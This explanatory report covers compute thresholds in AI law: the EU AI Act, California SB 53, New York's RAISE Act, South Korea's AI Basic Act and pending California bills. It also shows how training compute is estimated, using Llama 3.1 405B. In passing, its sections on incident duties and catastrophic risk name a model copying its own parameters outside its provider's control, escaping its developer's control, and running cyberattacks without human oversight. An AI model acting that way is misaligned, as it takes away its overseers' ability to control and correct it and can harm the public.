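# Compute and Energy Thresholds in the Regulation of General-Purpose AI Models

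## What are compute and energy thresholds, and why would a law use them?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation set by law. A developer that uses more than this amount to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on duties that other developers do not have. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations. An energy threshold would work the same way but measure electricity use. The AI Act has no energy threshold for models, although it requires developers to record how much energy their models consume.

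These rules concern general-purpose models, also called foundation models, which are large, trained on broad data, and able to do many different tasks. The chatbot ChatGPT runs on one. The Act's definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* page, requires "significant generality" and competence across a wide range of distinct tasks. That breadth makes these models awkward to regulate. An authority can judge software for sorting job applications by how employers use it, but a general-purpose model has no single use to examine.

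### Training, post-training and inference

A model consists of many numerical values, called parameters, arranged in a certain structure. During training, a computer runs large amounts of data through this structure and gradually adjusts the parameters until the model predicts the data well. Developers have traditionally done most of this work in one long run, called pre-training. In post-training, they then fine-tune the model on smaller, more specific datasets or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process rewards the better ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts the computation for fine-tuning at usually around 1% of that for pre-training, but also cites estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute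 would.

Once a model is in service, every answer takes further computation, a stage called inference. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train and takes about 3 × 10^11 for one inference. At that rate, a trillion inferences would take as much computation as the whole training run, and a model with hundreds of millions of users can run well over a trillion. The compute thresholds discussed here count only training, but the electricity a model consumes over its lifetime depends heavily on how much people use it.

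### Operations and watt-hours

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two floating-point numbers. Floating point is the format computers usually use for numbers with a fractional part.

FLOP is a count of the operations performed, and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Pistillo and colleagues compare the first to the distance a car has covered and the second to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week, one such chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or roughly a thousand for a year, if they all ran at full speed the whole time, which in practice they do not. The law treats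 the two runs alike because they use the same number of operations.

Electricity has a similar pair of units. A watt measures power, the rate at which a machine draws energy. A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A chip that draws 400 watts uses 67,200 watt-hours, or about 67 kilowatt-hours, in a week. On any given machine, operations and watt-hours go up together, but the ratio between them is not fixed, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt-hour and some data centres use more energy for cooling than others. A limit on FLOP therefore limits energy use only loosely.

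### Trigger, requirement and assurance

A number in a law can serve as a trigger, a requirement or assurance. A trigger is a measurable threshold that brings duties into force. For example, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks. A requirement is a level that the model itself must meet, such as a hypothetical limit on the watt-hours it uses per answer. Assurance is evidence that justifies confidence in a claim. For example, a developer might use a low score on a test of bioweapons knowledge to support the claim that a model is acceptably safe to release.

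A figure that works well in one of these roles may be useless in another. A trigger can be fairly rough, as long as it catches most of the models that matter and the duties it triggers are manageable for a developer caught by mistake. A requirement has to concern something that the developer can control and an authority can check. Assurance is the hardest role to fill, because the number has to be relevant to the harm in question. Crossing 10^25 FLOP does not breach the AI Act, and being above or below that threshold does not show whether a model is dangerous or safe.

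The EU requires developers to record energy use but sets no level, so this duty is none of the three. The Act's list of technical documentation, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, includes the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A developer that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used, according to the *Energy and resource efficiency* guidance from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

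### The case for training compute as a trigger

EU legislators were concerned about systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. Nobody can measure this risk directly. According to one of the Act's recitals, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the full range of a model's capabilities may only become clearer after release, when other companies start to work with it. A regulator who wants to act earlier needs a proxy, something easy to measure that can stand in for the risk.

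Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for a threshold, mainly because it correlates with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data. More compute goes with lower loss, and lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage, because they are more useful to someone who wants to misuse them, and because more people come to rely on them, so a fault does harm in more places. The link between compute and capability weakens over time as better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute.

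The other arguments are practical. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, from the model's design and the amount of data, and has good reason to do so because large runs are expensive. A law can therefore impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model against theft. Testing the finished model's capabilities would come too late for that.

Compute is also easy to calculate, and the result is a single figure. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions used to compare models, go out of date as models improve. A developer might also adjust its score on a particular benchmark to escape regulation without changing much else about the model. Evading a compute threshold is harder because, with a given design and training method, less compute produces a weaker model, which worries the regulator less.

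Outsiders can check the figure too. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much computing it has supplied without seeing the model's design or its training data. This kind of check is harder when a developer owns its data centres, because no separate supplier keeps the records.

Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more, so a compute threshold places duties on developers with a lot of money and not on universities and small firms. Estimates of the cost differ. Heim and Koessler put a run of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and one of 10^26 at about $70 million, while the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives tens of millions of euros for 10^25. The lower estimate may be lower partly because it assumes a rental price of $1.80 an hour for a then-current Nvidia chip, which Heim and Koessler call rather optimistic, and because it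 covers only the final large run, without staff or earlier experiments. By either estimate, a run of 10^25 operations cost far more than a university department could afford in 2024. But the amount of computation that a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years, so the threshold would have to rise to stay out of reach.

Only the argument from capability links compute to danger. The others concern how convenient compute is to measure, and would hold even if compute predicted nothing. The case for thresholds therefore depends on the scaling relationship, about which Heim and Koessler make only modest claims. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but all three correlations are imperfect, and they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Risk also depends heavily on circumstances outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it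 and how well institutions cope with attacks and failures.

They conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as an "initial filter" that picks out a small number of models for closer examination and exempts the many that are highly unlikely to cause large-scale harm. Because compute is a crude measure, exceeding the threshold should trigger only light or provisional duties. Developers above the threshold should report to the authorities and test their models, and the test results should determine which further safeguards are necessary. Some precautions, such as protecting the model against theft, can apply from the start, but a developer should be free to drop them if the model turns out to be harmless.

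EU law already uses a threshold in this way for online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks of their services. A platform with 44 million users may well do harm, but legislators had to draw the line somewhere, and user numbers are easy to establish.

Compute thresholds are also suited to only some risks. Models of any size can infringe copyright or expose personal data, so Heim and Koessler want rules on those matters to cover all general-purpose models. Discrimination in hiring or education depends largely on how an organisation applies a model, so compute is of little help there. They argue that in a full body of AI law, most requirements should not depend on training compute.

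Regulators are concerned with electricity consumption itself, whereas compute interests them because of what it may indicate. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) explains that training a large model takes a lot of compute and typically a significant amount of energy. Better performance has also depended strongly on larger models, which need more data and resources.

### How the compute line entered the law

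Proposals for a compute threshold were circulating by early 2023. In May of that year, OpenAI's leaders suggested a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold" as a starting point for governing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A few days later, Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today". Pistillo and colleagues record both statements.

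The European Parliament first took a different approach. On 14 June 2023 it adopted its amendments to the draft AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in its *Artificial Intelligence Act* file. Amendment 399, in the Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), inserts a new Article 28b on foundation models. Providers would have had to design their models to achieve "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" throughout the lifecycle, and to demonstrate these levels through methods such as evaluation with independent experts. (Corrigibility is how readily people can correct a system or shut it down.) Under the next point of the article, they would also have had to use applicable standards to reduce energy use, resource use and waste, and to build models whose energy consumption could be measured and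 logged.

These were requirements, and they covered every foundation model regardless of size. The article contains no figures, and it does not specify what level of performance is appropriate or for which of a model's many tasks. Providers were to take account of technical standards and of benchmarking guidance, which EU authorities had yet to develop. The duty to reduce energy use would apply only once the standards were published. In a separate recital, the European Parliament acknowledged that reliable information on the energy use of AI systems was limited, and wanted the Commission to introduce a method for measuring it.

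Compute did play a minor role in the Parliament's text. It defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources "above a very high threshold", again without a number. A new AI Office was to issue guidelines on where that threshold lay and keep a record of known runs in order to monitor the field.

The United States was the first to put a number into force. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), dated 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these models largely by their capabilities, such as substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make biological weapons. Companies had to report their training activities, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour.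 Until the Secretary set technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were primarily biological sequences.

The order also set a reporting threshold for computing clusters, expressed as a rate of 10^20 operations per second rather than a total. A cluster running at that speed would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported to have reached the general threshold by July 2024, so the order in effect targeted future models.

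The final AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, resembles the American order more than the Parliament's draft. Like the order, it defines its legal category by capability and uses compute as a practical way to identify the models that belong in it. It drops the draft's general requirement of appropriate performance and replaces a duty to reduce energy consumption with a duty to document it. With limited exceptions, all providers of general-purpose models must document them, and further duties apply to models with "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, including compute used for fine-tuning and other work to enhance the model before release. A provider can still try to show that its model poses no systemic risk.

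President Trump revoked the 2023 American order on 20 January 2025. A new order in 2026 uses a different kind of trigger, a classified benchmarking process that is to determine which models are covered based on their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Participation is voluntary, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* notes, whereas the 2023 order required developers to report.

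## Which laws use compute thresholds, and what happens when a model crosses one?

Now that the 2023 American order is no longer in force, the EU's AI Act has the most detailed compute rules. California, New York and South Korea also use training compute to decide which developers or models to oversee, and all three set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. A developer that crosses any of these thresholds may still train and sell its model, but it has to report on the model and manage its risks. A bill now before California's legislature would go further and limit what share of their computing power the largest developers may use for research.

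### Above 10^23 FLOP: general-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by the breadth of its capabilities, without a numerical threshold, so a developer cannot easily tell whether its model qualifies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer an indicative criterion. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text.

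The figure comes from one of the Act's recitals, which mentions models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. Training such a model typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. Compute is usually proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so the Commission could use one threshold instead of two. The condition about language reflects the Commission's view that no other kind of output gives a model such wide abilities. Image and video generators have narrower abilities, but they can still serve many purposes.

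The Commission raised the figure after a public consultation. Its earlier examples included several models below 10^23 FLOP, but academics and non-profit groups had trained those purely for research, and the Commission decided they were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

The criterion can misclassify models in either direction, in which case the Act's definition prevails. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the criterion because it generates text, but it is not general-purpose because it does a single job. A chess or weather model trained with the same amount of compute does not meet the criterion. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it does a wide range of tasks well. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement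 on the guidelines.

The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering the model through a chatbot or an app counts as placing it on the market. So does using it internally for processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

A provider of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, including the energy figures, ready for the authorities. It must also give information to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

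Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and the requirement to appoint a representative, but not from the duties on copyright and training content. The Commission interprets "open-source" strictly, excluding licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. The exemption ends if the model poses a systemic risk.

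### Above 10^25 FLOP: the presumption of systemic risk

The Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and it is then up to the provider to show otherwise.

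The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that the model will cross it. Providers will usually know before the model crosses the threshold, because they set aside chips for a large run well in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the compute before pre-training starts and, if the estimate is above the threshold, to notify it within two weeks. This may be months before the model exists. The notification includes the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and an explanation of how the provider calculated it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must still keep track of compute, because later fine-tuning and other enhancements add to the same total.

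Along with the notification, a provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The most direct argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission wants to see benchmark results, or forecast results if training is unfinished, and advises providers to add details such as the number of parameters and the training methods. It will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because in its view the risk remains and the provider must keep managing it.

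The standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve. A provider whose model is just above 10^25 FLOP should therefore find the presumption easier to rebut over time. The threshold stays the same unless the Commission changes it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Whether the Commission should change it is disputed.

The extra duties still apply while the Commission considers a provider's objection. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the model counts as having posed a systemic risk from the time it met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission may then reverse it.

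The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The Act lists criteria for designation, including the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of business users. This power partly makes up for the weakness of compute as a proxy for capability, since the Commission can designate a highly capable model that was trained with comparatively little compute. The duties begin when the provider learns of the designation. After six months, the provider may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

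If a provider does not notify the Commission that its model has crossed 10^25 FLOP, the Commission can still designate the model. The duties then apply from the date of the crossing, and the provider may face a fine for failing to notify.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies train existing models further. The Commission did not want each of them to become the provider of a new model, so it chose another indicative criterion based on compute. A company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the modification would have to use more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

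Often the company will not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, so it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses a systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. The substitute can be much stricter. In the example above, a company that did not know the original figure would become a provider after a sixth as much computation.

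The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same new data takes more computation. A fixed threshold would have covered small changes to large models but missed thorough changes to small ones.

A company that becomes a provider in this way must document only its own modification and the data it used. But if the original model posed a systemic risk, the Act presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The company must then notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties.

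The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently come near the one-third threshold, and it describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. But post-training can improve a model a great deal with little computation, so a modification could change a model's capabilities while staying far below the threshold. The threshold is only indicative, and a company that relies on it alone could overlook that the rule ultimately depends on whether the change to the model is significant.

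### The duties above 10^25 and their enforcement

A provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. Serious incidents include the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying its own parameters outside the provider's control. These duties last for the model's whole life, which the Commission counts from the start of the large pre-training run. The Commission treats everything the provider later develops from that run as the same model.

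Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice that the authorities have assessed as adequate. Providers that do not sign it must show compliance another way, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, require access to a model for testing, order measures to reduce risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

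The Commission plans to start with technical dialogues with providers and to use formal powers, such as fines, only when dialogue is not enough, according to its help page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice, according to the same page.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, still moved quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their risk duties. By November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

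The AI Office may not have enough staff for this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, aimed to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software for sorting job applications, but according to Lawfare the delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

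### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, leaves out the earlier bill's requirements that developers undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut a model down completely.

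SB 53 applies to "frontier developers". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025), from the last days before the bill passed, defines them as developers that have trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A developer that intends to use this much compute comes under the law as soon as training starts.

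Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report contains fairly basic information, such as the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

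The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk. It defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as one in which the model gives expert help with a chemical or biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

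The heavier duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish, follow and annually review a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they decide which capabilities could be catastrophic, what they do about them, and how they secure unreleased models against theft. They must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in their transparency reports and, normally every three months, send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their own internal use of their models.

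The law lets each developer decide the substance of its framework, including what counts as a dangerous capability and how to respond to one, and then requires the developer to follow what it has published. The maximum penalty is $1 million, far below the EU's. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that, in response to the bill's opponents, the legislature had cut the penalty from $10 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped a plan for independent audits.

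Because of the revenue condition, a well-funded new company with little revenue could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and face only the lighter duties, whereas in the EU it would face the full set. California also has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal and designation procedures, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside SB 53 however capable it is, and a developer above the threshold cannot win an exemption by showing that its model is mediocre.

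Only a new law can change California's threshold. An earlier draft would have let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the legislature removed that power. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature does not have to act on them.

### New York, Illinois and South Korea

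Two other states have followed California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the same $500 million revenue threshold. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours.

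South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also uses a compute threshold, which a presidential decree sets at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. If a system crosses the threshold, uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, the company responsible must identify and reduce the risks throughout the system's life and be ready to respond to safety incidents. All three conditions must be met, whereas SB 53 uses compute to separate frontier models from other foundation models.

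### Bills and drafts in December 2026

State laws of this kind may not last. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would create a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced it yet, and the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) points out that the draft could conflict with some of California's newest proposals. The draft's wording might well also override parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

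California's legislators introduced those proposals on 7 December 2026, the first day of their session. One of them, AB 1 or the ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, writes in *RTFB* that it would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP. The duties above the threshold would also become much heavier. The bill would place state-assigned evaluators with large developers and let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release. It would also require developers to address the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

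SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, uses compute differently. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain how it would work. They favour the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but are frank about its flaws.

The bill covers "very large frontier developers", defined as those that have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and have spent over $1 billion in the past 12 months on frontier research and development, including computing and staff pay. Because the bill uses spending rather than revenue, low revenue would not exempt a company with large research costs, though it might exempt that company from the heavier duties of SB 53.

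Two restrictions would then apply from 1 April 2027. The first is a cap on the percentage of its computing that a developer may use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. The second is a waiting period after each change to the parameters of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, during which the developer could not use the model to automate frontier research. The developer could still train and test the model further, serve it to customers, or use it for safety and security work. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait.

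From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could also slow progress in other ways, or require developers to spend a minimum amount of compute on safety. Developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among research, reducing risks and serving customers. For each day of each violation, a court could fine a developer up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue (also left blank), whichever is greater.

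| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Extra conditions | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (guidance only) | Generates language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Provider can rebut; Commission can designate models below | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
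| California SB 53, all frontier developers | 10^26 operations | None | Transparency and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 53, large developers | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | As above, plus a published framework and risk summaries | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed; takes effect January 2027 |
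| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | Most advanced technology; serious potential impact | Risk management, incident response | In force since January 2026 |
| California AB 1 | 10^25 FLOP | Some duties for large developers only | SB 53 duties, tightened, plus state-assigned evaluators | Bill |
| California SB 27 | 10^25 FLOP | Over $1 billion a year on frontier research | Cap on research compute, waiting period, monthly reports | Bill |

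### From a trigger to a limit

The laws now in force let a developer use as much compute as it likes, provided it accepts the duties that follow. SB 27 would instead make it illegal for a developer to exceed a cap on the compute it uses for research. The cap would take effect at a trigger of 10^25 FLOP and $1 billion, and it would apply to the company as a whole rather than to individual models.

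The cap limits the share of a developer's computation that goes to frontier research. If the legislature set it at 50%, a developer that performed 10^28 operations a year, 6 × 10^27 of them for frontier research, could comply by moving 10^27 operations from research to other uses. It could also keep all of its research and perform another 2 × 10^27 operations for customers, which would raise its total to 1.2 × 10^28. A developer that doubled its stock of chips could double its research as well. The cap would therefore constrain developers most in the short term, while their computing capacity is more or less fixed, and it would not stop a developer from using its whole research allowance on one training run.

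A cap also needs more careful measurement than a trigger. A 20% error in a developer's estimate makes no difference to its duties under the AI Act unless its model is close to the threshold. Under a cap, every developer has a reason to operate at the limit, so small choices about what counts as research could decide whether it is breaking the law. SB 27 would count operations but let each developer choose how to measure them. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to pick the measurement method and the allocation of chips that make their research share look smallest. Independent checks of the monthly reports would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit until then.

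Developers might also move research beyond the reach of the rules. A start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research with no waiting period and without adding to the large developer's total, and the large developer might later obtain the results.

Lifland and colleagues are more worried about the exemption for smaller models. Staying below a compute threshold normally leaves a developer with a weaker model, which discourages developers from doing so, but this deterrent is much less effective when the aim is to slow research. Algorithms improve so quickly that a newly trained model below 10^25 FLOP can probably outperform the larger but months-old models that the waiting period would still allow. A developer could therefore use small new models for its research and lose little. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

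A cap of this kind is contentious even among people who want stronger rules. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but would not have a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He also reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon likes AB 1 but has doubts about capping the fraction of compute used for research.

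## How is training compute counted and checked?

Every compute threshold in these laws is a number of operations. Developers estimate how many operations a training run used, either from the model's design and the amount of training data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. They also have to decide which computation to include. Regulators then have to decide how far to trust the estimate, because the developer supplies nearly all the information behind it.

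The European Commission explains how to make these estimates in an annex to its 2025 guidelines, for which it took advice from a pool of outside experts. Four of them, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), set out their views in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service. (Heim also wrote the 2024 paper with Koessler.) The Commission's rules differ from their advice on some points, and these differences can change a model's total substantially.

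### Estimating from the model: 6 × parameters × tokens

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training on a token involves a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. In the backward pass, the computer works back from the error in that prediction to calculate how each parameter should change.

During the forward pass, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer of the model and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter. The backward pass takes about four: a multiplication and an addition to find the change to the parameter, and another pair to carry the error back to the layer before. Each token therefore costs about six operations per parameter, which gives the formula

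C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024, makes a good test because Meta published the inputs for both methods of estimation. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, the model has 405 billion parameters and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives

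6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which is the figure Meta reports and nearly four times the EU's threshold.

The formula leaves out some computation, mainly in attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a text. Attention takes more computation as texts get longer. Only about 5% of Llama's training involved very long texts, and a more detailed calculation in the JRC study gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 6% more than the formula. The chip maker Nvidia's figure for training the same model on a sequence of 8,192 tokens is 2.17 × 10^16 operations, or about 6.5 per parameter per token. The short formula is close enough for most models, but a developer that trained mostly on very long texts would need the detailed calculation.

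The formula needs adjusting when only part of the model is active. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every parameter is used for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few groups of parameters, called experts, and N should include only the active parameters. For a model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have to notify the Commission.

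A similar adjustment applies when a developer freezes some parameters, for example to add image recognition to a finished language model. Each frozen parameter requires four operations per token instead of six, because the computer still passes the error back through it but does not calculate an update for it.

### Estimating from the chips: number × speed × time × utilisation

The hardware method ignores the model's design and looks at the machines:

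C = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the most operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the training run achieves. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for the results of earlier steps.

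Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips at a time. The model card for the whole Llama 3.1 family, on Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* page, gives a total of 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one chip.) If all 16,384 chips had run throughout, the training would have taken about 78 days. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a utilisation of between 38% and 43%, depending on the stage of training. With the 41% that Meta reports for training on normal-length texts with all 16,384 chips, the calculation runs as follows:

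- 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- × 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second ≈ 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed
- × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

With 38% the result is 4.2 × 10^25, and with 43% it is 4.7 × 10^25.

This calculation depends on the number format. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, at 1,979 trillion operations per second, so a developer that used the wrong peak speed would double or halve its estimate. The European Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of precision. Erben and colleagues agree in principle, since models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well in either format. But for one experimental design, which replaces multiplications with additions, they suggest cutting the factor of 6 in the parameter formula to 0.16, based on the energy the design saves. Removing the multiplications would at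 most halve the number of operations, so the proposed factor in effect measures energy rather than operations.

### How far apart the two estimates are

For Llama 3.1 405B, the hardware estimate of 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP is about 19% higher than the parameter estimate of 3.8 × 10^25. Attention accounts for part of the gap, and lost time probably accounts for much of the rest. In one 54-day period, Meta's training run stopped 466 times, mostly because of faulty hardware, and Meta reports only that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If a tenth of the GPU-hours were lost, the hardware estimate falls to 4.05 × 10^25, almost exactly the detailed figure. Some of that agreement may be luck, because Meta does not break down the GPU-hours, which may include work other than pre-training.

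The Commission lets providers use any method, as long as in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30%. A reported figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore cover a range of about 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25, and the hardware estimate falls well inside it.

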